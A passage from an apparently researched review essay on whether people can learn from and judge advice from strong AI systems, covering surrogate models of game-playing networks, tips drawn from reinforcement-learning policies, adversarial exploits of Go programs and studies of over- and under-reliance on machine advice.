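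Their fidelity score is the share of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\}$$

The surrogates were also tested by letting them play. The table gives their LunarLander scores as a percentage of the original network's. DQN, PPO and A2C are three standard training methods.

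| Original trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The decision tree for the DQN network chose the same action as the original in 78.0% of states, and logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half the original's score, while logistic regression earned almost twice the original's score. The tree must have disagreed with the original at worse moments, or with worse consequences. Logistic regression presumably avoided some of the original's mistakes. Its higher score doesn't make it a more faithful copy, and it could mislead someone who wanted to understand the original network.

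Linear regression failed because it treats action numbers as quantities. When the evidence is split between actions 6 and 8, it picks 7, which may be a completely different action. A high fidelity score means little if the original model's choices are easy to predict. The A2C networks for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner repeated one action throughout, so a decision tree with no splits copied them perfectly.

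Small errors can also accumulate. Qian and colleagues fitted their surrogates only to situations that the original network reached. After a mistake, a surrogate may reach a situation that the original would have avoided and that its training didn't cover. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a training method that deals with this by letting the tree act and adding the situations it reaches to the training data. A chess player who learns a surrogate of an engine's judgement would face the same problem, because her own moves would soon lead to positions the engine would have avoided.

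In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision trees matched the scores of the DQN and PPO networks almost exactly, so Qian and colleagues used a Ms. Pac-Man tree to test whether people could read one. They showed 50 participants the tree and asked them to work out its action in four situations. The tree is made up of questions like "is feature 13 at most 0.81?" Feature 13 is a number produced by a neural network and has no known meaning, so someone can follow the tree perfectly without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man.

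The four situations in the test may also belong to a different tree from the published one, because they list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree starts with feature 13 and a threshold below 1. More importantly, the researchers cut the trees to three levels of questions for display but used the full trees to measure fidelity and scores. The good scores therefore don't show whether the small, readable tree that people saw is faithful.

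Zhang and colleagues extract only the questions in the tree that lead to the agent's action in the current situation, and a language model puts them into words. Participants who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. Each explanation can be short even when the tree is large, but a reader would have to see many explanations to learn the rest of the tree.

### Size, fidelity and search

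Adding more terms to a surrogate usually makes it more faithful and harder to learn. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a way to control this directly, by limiting how many features a linear model may use:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_i (y_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights}$$

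For a chess engine, $y_i$ would be its evaluation of position $i$ and $\mathbf{x}_i$ a list of concept scores. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 concepts from 100, but modern methods can find the best one without checking them all. Researchers could repeat the fit for 5, 10, 50 and 500 concepts and measure decision fidelity each time. If fidelity rose quickly and then levelled off with the simpler model's choices close to the engine's, a short list of concepts would capture much of the engine's judgement.

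Even a faithful short list wouldn't be the only one. Vidal and Ferry discuss the Rashomon effect, where many different models often predict about equally well. One surrogate might predict an engine's choices from king safety and another from piece mobility, since an exposed king and restricted pieces often occur together. A player could use either surrogate but couldn't tell from it what the engine's network relies on.

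Surrogates without search do worst in tactical positions. Suppose White's queen captures a defended knight. A table of piece values then puts White three pawns ahead, but Black takes the queen, leaving White six pawns behind. The table was wrong by nine pawns, while its error after a quiet move might be a fraction of a pawn. These errors differ too much to cancel in the ranking formula.

Stockfish searches further ahead while captures are in progress, so its evaluation function doesn't have to judge positions in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through one, so its network has to anticipate some of what follows. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this difference when they predicted Stockfish 8's evaluation from AlphaZero's activations. They examined the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could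 capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange.

An engine's judgement therefore comes from both its evaluation function and its search, and how much the evaluation function has to contain depends on the search. The same is true when a person uses a surrogate in her head. A player who works through the captures before comparing the resulting quiet positions avoids the nine-pawn errors, because her calculation replaces the engine's search. If she miscalculates the exchange, a more faithful surrogate won't correct the mistake.

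## Do people decide better with simple rules drawn from a strong system?

Beginners make somewhat better decisions with one short rule taken from a stronger system, if the rule corrects a serious mistake and they can follow it. A more complicated rule can leave them worse off than no rule. Researchers have tested this by giving people a tip, a flowchart or a set of rules and then scoring their choices. The participants were novices at small games and planning problems, so nobody knows whether experts would benefit in the same way.

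### Choosing one tip

In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) asked online workers to run a virtual kitchen. Each player had to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the kitchen's three virtual workers did these jobs at very different speeds.

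| Steps needed | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players discover these speeds only by assigning the jobs. The game is difficult because players sometimes do better by leaving a worker idle until a suitable job comes up. Perfect play takes 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the other two workers need at least 34 steps.

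The researchers first recorded 355 people playing without help. They also trained a neural network to play the game well by trial and error, and used it to estimate $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected result if the player takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays perfectly from then on. A tip $\rho$ tells the player to take a certain action in certain situations. Its estimated benefit, averaged over $k$ recorded games, is

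$$\text{gain}(\rho) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{t\,:\,\rho \text{ applies}} \big[\,Q^*(s_{i,t}, \rho) - Q^*(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\,\big]$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is what player $i$ actually did at step $t$. Suppose players make one mistake five times a game and lose a fifth of a step each time, and make another mistake once and lose three steps. A tip that prevents the first gains one step and a tip that prevents the second gains three, so the algorithm picks the second. It therefore looks for costly mistakes, which needn't be the most frequent ones. The researchers also discarded tips that rarely applied or that contradicted the network more than half the time.

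The algorithm chose "Chef should never plate" for the full kitchen and "Server should cook twice" for the kitchen without a chef. The server needs to help cook in the second case because the sous-chef can't do most of the cooking and still finish the other work in time. The tip looks wrong because the server is the slowest cook, and players had just spent two rounds learning to keep her away from the stove.

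### What the players gained

New players then received either this tip, no tip or one of two alternatives. The first alternative came from a simpler algorithm, which looked for common actions of the strong policy without accounting for how much they mattered. The second was the tip that earlier players most often recommended after finishing the game. The average results for the last round come from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

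| Tip | Steps, full kitchen | Steps, no chef |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| Chosen for its estimated gain | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| Chosen for its frequency | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| Recommended by earlier players | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Perfect play | 20 | 34 |

The article's main text gives 22.5 steps for the best tip in the full kitchen, which doesn't match the appendix. The tip closed a little over a fifth of the gap between unaided players and perfect play in the full kitchen, and a little under a fifth without the chef. The effect is modest but clearly real, since 1,317 people played the first version and 1,011 the second.

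The averages hide a much larger effect on some players. Without the chef, 19% of those who saw the best tip played the last round perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. If 19% of the group took 34 steps, the rest must have averaged

$$\frac{37.14 - 0.19 \times 34}{0.81} \approx 37.9$$

which is no better than the players who had no tip. The players who reached perfection were probably stronger than average to begin with, so some of the others may have gained a little. Still, about a fifth of the players seem to have worked out the whole solution with the help of the tip, and most of the others got little from it.

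Experienced players gave worse advice than the algorithm. For the kitchen without a chef, they recommended that the server cook once, when she should cook twice. Cooking only once rules out a perfect game. Bastani and colleagues found that even the best of these players didn't recommend anything better.

The tip chosen for its frequency, that the sous-chef should plate twice, was true of perfect play but made people play worse. Plating happens late in the game and doesn't help with cooking, which is the bottleneck. A correct fact about a strong system's play can therefore be bad advice for someone who doesn't know the rest of the strategy.

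Even the best tip saved players fewer steps than Bastani and colleagues' algorithm predicted. It saved about 0.9 steps in the full kitchen, compared with a predicted 2.1, and about 0.7 without the chef, compared with a predicted 1.8. Many players didn't follow the tip, which explains part of the shortfall. Narayanan and colleagues also criticise the method for valuing each action as if the player would continue perfectly. A beginner who follows the tip and then assigns the remaining jobs badly won't get that value.

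The analysis also includes only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started the harder version. One reason for exclusion was failing to finish a round within 45 steps. If the tips changed how many people failed to finish, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

### Did players learn more than the tip said?

Players who saw "Server should cook twice" also learned to follow other parts of the perfect strategy that nobody had told them about. They more often had the server chop only once and the sous-chef plate twice. Players in the other groups didn't pick up the whole strategy in this way. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people combined the tip with their own experience to discover more than the tip contained.

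The tip alone could explain part of this. Cooking two burgers takes up at least 24 of the server's 34 steps, which leaves her little time to chop, so the sous-chef has to do more of it. But a perfect game also depends on the order of the jobs. For example, the second burger to come off the stove has to wait until the third and fourth have been cooked. The tip doesn't cover the order, so the players who reached 34 steps must have worked out a good deal themselves.

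The share of players who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. Several wrote afterwards that they had ignored it at first because the server was so slow, then tried it when their own approach failed. Others gave up on it, including one who wrote, "I couldn't figure out how to incorporate it successfully." In a small pilot study of 90 players, telling people that the tip came from an AI algorithm made no clear difference.

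In a second experiment, with 1,496 participants, Bastani and colleagues tried to make people follow the tip sooner. One group was paid to follow it in the first two rounds after the chef left, another read that successful players had followed it, and a third got both the payment and the message. Compared with the tip alone, payment raised compliance by 18% and saved 0.4 steps in the last round, when these incentives had ended. Payment and the message together raised compliance by 13% but saved only 0.01 steps, and the message alone had no significant effect on the number of steps.

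The researchers conclude from this that compliance isn't enough, and describe the 0.4 steps as a very small gain. It is small relative to a 37-step game, but the tip had saved only about 0.7 steps in the first experiment. The two payment groups' results also differ so much that some of the difference must be due to chance. A fairer reading is that getting people to follow a tip may help, but by much less than the rise in compliance suggests.

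None of this shows that players absorbed the strategy. The tip was on display in the rounds that counted, and every round without the chef was the same puzzle. "Server should cook twice" is correct only for four burgers and these speeds. A player who understood why it works could adapt to six burgers or a faster server. The researchers could have tested for that understanding by removing the tip and changing the kitchen.

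### Turning a whole policy into a flowchart

A single tip leaves the player to find the rest of the strategy. The alternative is to write down a complete procedure, which Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, do for decisions about planning. Before choosing a route for a road trip, for example, someone has to decide which destinations to look up, in what order, and when to stop. Looking things up takes time, so the best planning strategy $h$ is the one with the highest

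$$\text{expected value of the final choice} - \text{expected cost of the thinking}$$

A machine can learn a strategy that does well on this measure, but people can't read the resulting policy. Skirzyński and colleagues developed an algorithm, AI-Interpret, that turns the policy into a flowchart in four steps.

1. It records many decisions by the policy and describes each one with yes-or-no features that the researchers have written, such as whether a destination is at the end of the route.
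2. It groups similar decisions together.
3. It looks for a short logical rule that reproduces the decisions, of the form "look this up if A and B are true, or if C is true". The researchers set the maximum number of conditions that "and" can join.
4. It lets the rule make decisions by itself and checks whether it earns at least a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's average reward. If not, it drops the group of decisions that is hardest to describe and tries again.

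The last step sets an explicit limit on how much strength can be lost in simplification. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the algorithm accepts a rule that earns 90% of the original reward, even if the rule differs from the policy in many situations. This avoids the problem with surrogates that match a system most of the time but fail when mistakes matter most. However, the flowchart may leave out the policy's odder decisions, some of which could be its best, because they are hard to describe.

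People given the flowcharts planned significantly better and made better decisions in three large online experiments, each with a different kind of planning problem. In a fourth experiment, the flowchart helped people significantly more than training with feedback on how well they had done and what the right decision would have been.

That comparison matters for chess and Go because a player who reviews her games with an engine gets roughly this kind of feedback and has to work out the general rule herself. She might learn faster if somebody could write the rule down for her. But these planning problems had only three steps, and a short flowchart could capture a good strategy for them. The surrogates that researchers have fitted to chess engines suggest that no flowchart of that size would come close to 90% of an engine's strength. The flowcharts are also decision aids, so following one correctly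 is compliance and doesn't show that a person has learned the strategy.

### A rule that helped and a rule that harmed

Michie's criterion for ultra-strong learning requires people to do better unaided after studying what a machine has learned. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration in 2018, in which people became better at classifying new examples after seeing logical rules that a machine had learned from other examples. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, which Muggleton co-wrote, extends the test to games and looks for cases where the rules make people play worse.

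The first attempts used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect among London undergraduates, German school pupils or online workers. The adults already played well, so they had little room to improve, and the information overwhelmed the pupils. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has the same structure but which few players would recognise. Players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

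A program learned three rules for the first player. The rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories in a winning set and the third is still free.

- To win in one move, complete a set.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and then apply the rule for winning in two.

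Everyone took a test of 15 positions, practised on nine more with the correct answers, and took a second test. During practice, half the participants also saw the rules applied to each position in words and pictures. The second test did not include these explanations, so its scores measured what people had retained, although its positions were rotated or mirrored versions of the old ones.

The main analysis covers 58 online workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. Those who had seen the rules did better than those who had practised alone on positions with a win in two moves (p = 0.028), but worse on positions with a win in three (p = 0.005). The rule for winning in one move made no difference.

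The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because there were three kinds of position to compare, a cautious analyst would accept only p-values below about 0.017, and the p-value for the helpful rule is higher than that. A second sample of university students had only seven people in one group and two in the other, too few to settle the question.

Ai and colleagues explain the results with two limits, which together make up their cognitive window. The first concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and estimate how many rules of a given length there are as

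$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $n$ is the number of clauses in the rule, $m$ is the number of templates for building a clause, $p$ is the number of basic ideas, and $j$ is the most conditions a clause can have. In the Island Game there are four templates, two basic ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions. That gives about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The rule for winning in three has seven. If a rule is beyond this limit, people learn only part of it, and a partial rule can be worse than their own common sense.

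The second limit is that a rule can't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. The researchers measure effort by adding up all the symbols a person would have to keep in mind while applying the rule. The rule for winning in one move is just to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway. The rule for winning in two moves saves work because people can count pairs instead of thinking through every reply.

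This account is sensible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same study, by asking some participants to describe their strategies. The online workers' descriptions rarely had more than two clauses, and the students' rarely had more than four. With only three rules, many other explanations would fit the results equally well. The longest rule also went with the hardest positions, and people may have got tired or confused by the pictures.

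People can also benefit from a rule without being able to state it. Among the online workers who had seen the rules, only 2 of 37 written descriptions of a two-move win were good, compared with 1 of 33 in the other group. Nobody in either group described a three-move win well.

### Endgames and poker

Chess endgames and poker are closer to what experts play, and programs have solved many endgames completely. The resulting tables, called tablebases, give the result and often the number of moves to checkmate, but no reasons. Ai and colleagues recount that early attempts to compress such tables into decision trees produced trees so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

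Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, divide an endgame such as king and queen against king and rook into stages with different goals. Each stage gets its own simple evaluation function, which the program combines with search. They want a strategy that gives insight into the endgame and reaches its goals reliably, as a human expert would, even if it takes longer than necessary.

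The loss of strength is therefore a loss of speed, which often doesn't change the result. King, bishop and knight against king is one of the hardest basic endgames, and perfect play needs up to 33 moves to give checkmate. The rules allow 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move before the defender can claim a draw. A player who wastes 15 moves still wins, although many of her moves may have differed from the tablebase's. A teacher can give up a lot of decision fidelity here in return for a method that students remember.

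*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009) applies a partly automatic method to this endgame. It combines search with argument-based machine learning, in which a human expert explains selected examples and the program looks for rules that fit the explanations. The expert helps put the machine's knowledge into human terms for students to learn. A later program, which Guid, Možina and colleagues describe in *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, records what each student has learned and uses search to check the student's solutions. A student can then play a move that differs from the textbook and find out whether it still works, which the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles couldn't do.

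Simplifying a poker strategy costs money. The strongest programs approximate an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game, and store it in enormous files. In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for rules that a person could remember. They solved many small poker games with randomly varied chances of holding each hand, trained algorithms to play well in new games, and drew several general rules from the results. In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) found a simple rule that performs significantly better than the best earlier one.

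Both teams say that people can easily apply their rules. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that players win more with them. How much a player loses by following a simple rule also depends on the opponent. A player who always follows the same rule may lose nothing against amateurs who never notice it, but a professional who works it out can choose her bets to exploit it. The equilibrium strategy is so complicated partly because it prevents such exploitation.

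## When is it right to reject the machine's advice?

A player should reject an engine's move if she can't handle the position it leads to, or if the engine's evaluation is wrong. Club players often have trouble with the follow-up. Serious engine errors are much rarer, and people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes unless they already know what to look for.

### A strong move with a hard follow-up

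Suppose a club player is choosing between two moves. If she played the rest of the game perfectly, move A, which starts an attack, would win 90% of the time, and move B, a quiet move, would win 70%. An engine recommends A. But she won't play perfectly, and against the same opponent she wins 45% of the time after A and 60% after B.

Write $Q^*(a)$ for her winning chance after move $a$ with perfect play, and $Q^H(a)$ for her chance with her usual play. The difference is the cost of her later mistakes:

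$$L(a) = Q^*(a) - Q^H(a)$$

This cost is 45 points after A and 10 points after B. She does better with B whenever

$$L(A) - L(B) > Q^*(A) - Q^*(B)$$

With perfect play, A is 20 points better than B, but her mistakes lose her 35 more points after A, so B is the better move for her by 15 points.

A few difficult moves are enough to produce a gap like this. Suppose the attack needs five accurate moves in a row and the quiet move needs only one. If she finds each of them 87% of the time and any miss loses the game, her chances are

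$$0.9 \times 0.87^5 \approx 0.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 0.87 \approx 0.61$$

If she improved enough to find each move 94% of the time, the two choices would be about equal, and above that rate the attack would be better. The right advice therefore changes as she improves, but she may never improve that much if she always avoids difficult positions.

This matters more for weaker players. Narayanan and colleagues took 500,000 positions from online games, changed one move in each and had their model of human play finish the game 64 times. For players rated 800, the human-value move, meaning the one with the highest $Q^H$, raised the win rate by about 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's move did. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points.

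The same model both chose the moves and simulated the players, so part of this advantage is built into the test. If the model is wrong about what club players can handle, the simulation will repeat the error instead of exposing it.

The researchers' test with 20 real players avoids some of this problem. Each person played ten games that began just after a human-value move, ten after Stockfish's move, and ten after a typical human move. They played against the model, set to a similar rating, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The human-value moves did better than Stockfish's only for players rated below 2000, and the gap was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players.

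A gap of 35 points is far from typical, because the researchers only used positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over both alternatives. They did this because the average difference is so small that a test on ordinary positions might have taken tens of thousands of games. Choosing the largest predictions also tends to select the model's largest errors, which could be why the predicted advantage disappeared for the strongest players. The experiment is good evidence that Stockfish's best move is sometimes a bad move for a club player, but the best estimate of the average effect is still the small one from simulation.

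The participants also had no advice to reject, since the recommended move was already on the board when they started. The study shows which moves suited them, but not whether they would have known this themselves. A club player who turns down Stockfish's sacrifice might be right about her own limits, or she might just dislike giving up material.

### One tip or continuous help

A difficult move is less risky if the engine's advice will also be available for the moves that follow. Narayanan and colleagues simulated whole games in which the player received advice repeatedly. For players rated 800, human-value advice beat Stockfish's even when advice replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only when advice replaced no more than about 5% of their moves. Above that level, Stockfish's advice won more games because the player no longer had to find most of the difficult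 moves alone.

A chess player who prepares an opening with an engine has to play without it once the prepared line ends, so she has more reason to choose a position she understands, even if the engine rates another higher. She wouldn't have this reason if she could follow the engine for the whole game, but then she would only be complying with its advice.

The worst option can be to follow an engine half the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, analyse what happens when someone follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they usually do. In one of their examples, a person's usual route is worth 0.5 and the machine's route is worth 0.55. The machine's route passes through an unfamiliar situation in which the person's usual habit leads to disaster. The expected result is

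$$R(\theta) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$$

Someone who always follows the advice gets 0.55, compared with 0.5 for always ignoring it and 0.275 for following it half the time. In this example, the advice does harm unless the person follows it more than 95% of the time.

An adviser can avoid this by taking $\theta$ into account. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice for a known $\theta$ never leaves the person worse off than no advice, partly because the adviser can always recommend what the person already does. They also simulated advice on when to repair a machine, given to an operator whose habit was never to repair it. Advice that assumed perfect obedience gave results up to 13.34% worse than advice that allowed for the operator's actual behaviour. When $\theta$ was above 0.88, the two kinds of advice gave the same results.

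These calculations are about invented operators, and real people don't follow advice at random. A chess player probably accepts the recommendations she understands and rejects the strange ones, which may be the ones the plan depends on. She should therefore decide whether to accept an engine's whole plan before she starts it. If she accepts a sacrifice and then rejects the quiet move that justifies it, she has given up the material for nothing.

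### Engines built for weaker partners

Strong engines can learn to play moves that a weaker partner can follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built such engines and tested them in a form of team chess where each team had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which would play it. The weak engine on both teams was a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100. The strong engine was one of the new engines on one team and Leela Chess Zero on the other.

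All three of the researchers' designs beat Leela's team. The most successful one considers who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average outcome. It scored 66.5%, counting draws as half a win, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another design searches ahead using only Maia's judgement. Its team also won, although the design scored just 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

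The average loss of win probability per move shows how the most successful design did it.

| Average loss per move, percentage points | Strong engine | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|
| Team with the partner-aware engine | 1.37 | 3.37 |
| Team with Leela | 1.16 | 4.21 |

The partner-aware engine's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner. Some of this gap came from traps, as the engine steered its own partner into easier positions and the opposing team's weak player into harder ones. A human player has the same two reasons to prefer an engine's second choice.

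Strong human players already make such adjustments for a partner. In the "hand and brain" variant of chess, one player names the type of piece to move and a partner chooses the move. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who says that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks a worse option that suits the partner better.

The weak partners in these tests were all programs, and the engines adapted to them quite narrowly. Hamade and colleagues also paired their most successful design with models of 23 individual online players, but gave it only a general model of players with similar ratings. Its median score fell to 53.3%, although it still won significantly with 18 of the 23. Engines designed for Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but made different mistakes. A rating is therefore only a rough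 guide to which moves a particular person can handle.

Models of human play have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of people's moves in online blitz games, compared with about 52% for the original Maia. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings into account and predicts both the next move and the result of the game, so it can serve as a human value function. But it learned from fast games, and a move that is too hard to follow up in a three-minute game may be manageable in a tournament game lasting hours.

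### Which engine lines can a person follow?

Engines could also help players by showing how hard a line is to play, alongside its evaluation. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a measure for this. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves at step $i$ of its main line. The chance that a player finds the best move is

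$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_i/\Delta_0}}$$

where $\Delta_0$ describes how well the player can tell moves apart. Barthelemy sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The entropy of a line of eight moves, four by each side, is

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} \log_2 p_i$$

If the gap is 50 centipawns at every step, a beginner has about a 2% chance of finding all eight moves, and the entropy is 5.5 bits. An expert has a 95% chance, and the entropy is 0.1 bits. Barthelemy treats 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as roughly what people can manage.

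Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. For experts, it was often below 4 bits, and difficult lines were concentrated in positions where neither side led by a pawn or more, which made up about 64% of the positions. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value, especially for weaker players.

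This goes further than the evidence allows. He chose the three values of $\Delta_0$ from rough earlier estimates, and no one in the study tried to follow a line. The measure also treats a hard choice as a problem even when a mistake would be harmless. If two moves are almost equally good, a player will often miss the better one but lose almost nothing. Under Barthelemy's own assumptions, the average loss at each step is

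$$\Delta_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\Delta_i/\Delta_0}}$$

For a beginner, this comes to about 5 centipawns when the gap is 10, 28 when it is 130, and 3 when it is 500. Mid-sized gaps do the most harm because they are big enough to matter and a beginner can still miss them.

The last of these figures is doubtful too, because the formula assumes that people nearly always find a move when it is far better than the rest. That is true of recapturing a queen, but not of a quiet move that is the only way to win in the middle of an attack. An attack made up of such moves would have an entropy close to zero, even though most club players would go wrong in it. A human value function is a better guide because it learns from people's actual results.

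Experts weigh this kind of risk for themselves. Shin Jinseo played KataGo in a two-stone match, a handicap worth about 17 points of territory according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game badly after an unexpected move early on. In the second, he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points after 299 moves. He then won the deciding game by eleven and a half points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

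He led by 17 points, so he could give up a point or two in exchange for a simpler game. 羊城晚报 explains that top players try to avoid fights with an AI because, if it starts one, they can be almost certain that it has already worked out the follow-up. The conditions also helped him, since he had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

### When the engine is wrong

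Superhuman Go programs have a serious weakness that amateurs can understand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent doesn't play Go well, but it wins because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones and detects the danger too late. Human experts have used the same weakness to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

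A player can't rely on a second engine to catch this mistake. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and other strong programs as having the same vulnerability. These programs all used the same general type of neural network, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained one with a different type, and it was vulnerable too. The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn how such groups get captured.

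Tseng and colleagues tested two other repairs. KataGo's developers had already been using one of them, adding problem positions to the program's training since December 2022. The improved program reliably beat the original opponent, but new opponents found variations that beat it. One of them won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another opponent exploited a completely different weakness in an earlier network.

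In the other repair, the program trained against an opponent, and the opponent then trained against the improved program, for nine rounds. The final version of the program could beat all the earlier opponents, but a newly trained opponent still won 81% of its games against it at a moderate search setting. Training that opponent took less than 5% as much computing power as training the program. To a human, the new tricks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against.

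The blind spot probably still exists. KataGo's project log has entries about new and stronger networks up to April 2026, but no announcement of a fix. The published tests stop at the May 2024 network, so later versions may be harder to exploit.

These positions rarely come up unless someone is aiming for them, so they give players no reason to distrust KataGo in general. As an invented example, suppose an engine makes a serious mistake in one position out of 1,000, and a strong player objects to 90% of its mistakes but also to 2% of its good moves. In 100,000 positions, she would object to 90 mistakes and 1,998 good moves, so only about 4% of her objections would be right.

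The calculation changes if she recognises a type of position in which the engine is known to fail. If the engine were wrong in half of those positions, about 98% of her objections would be right. A Go player who sees one of these large groups should therefore trust her own reading of whether the group is safe. A general feeling that the engine's move is wrong is much weaker evidence.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

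Many people accept a machine's wrong answers even when they could easily check them. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026) gave people reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answer was correct. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter summary of the experiments, participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles and followed it about 80% of the time when it was wrong.

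Correct AI answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when its answer was wrong, so their confidence did not help them decide whether to accept it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Surrender isn't always a bad policy if the aim is to get the right answer. If the AI is correct a fraction $q$ of the time and the two effects stay the same size, the average change in accuracy is

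$$25q - 15(1-q)$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above 37.5%. A chess engine is right far more often than that, and a player who accepted all its moves would play much better for as long as she had it. But she wouldn't be practising her own judgement, which she needs if she wants to play well without it.

Other people make the opposite mistake and override the machine too often. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite Kesavan and Kushwaha's field experiment at a car-parts retailer, published in 2020. The firm's merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their changes raised profits on newer products, for which the tool had little sales history, and lowered them on products in decline.

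Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba also had good reasons for some of their rejections. The software that recommended a box for each order didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Engineers then changed the recommendations for orders where they expected workers to disagree. Workers rejected 19.3% fewer recommendations, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

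People in both cases were right to reject the advice when they had relevant information that the machine lacked. A chess player has such information when she knows that she has two minutes left, that her opponent defends badly or that a draw would win her the tournament. She has no such advantage when she only disagrees with Stockfish about who has the better position.

The puzzle solvers trusted the machine too much and the merchants trusted it too little, but these studies can't show why. The reason could be that the merchants were experts making decisions in their own field, or that the puzzle solvers had little at stake and could save effort by accepting an answer.

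### Honest and dishonest advisers

Advice is even harder to judge when an adviser may be trying to mislead. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had an honest adviser compete for influence with one who lied strategically. Their game theory suggests that an adviser whom people are ignoring benefits from lying. The strategic adviser gained more influence over the participants than the honest one, and discussing the advice in pairs or deciding by majority didn't protect them.

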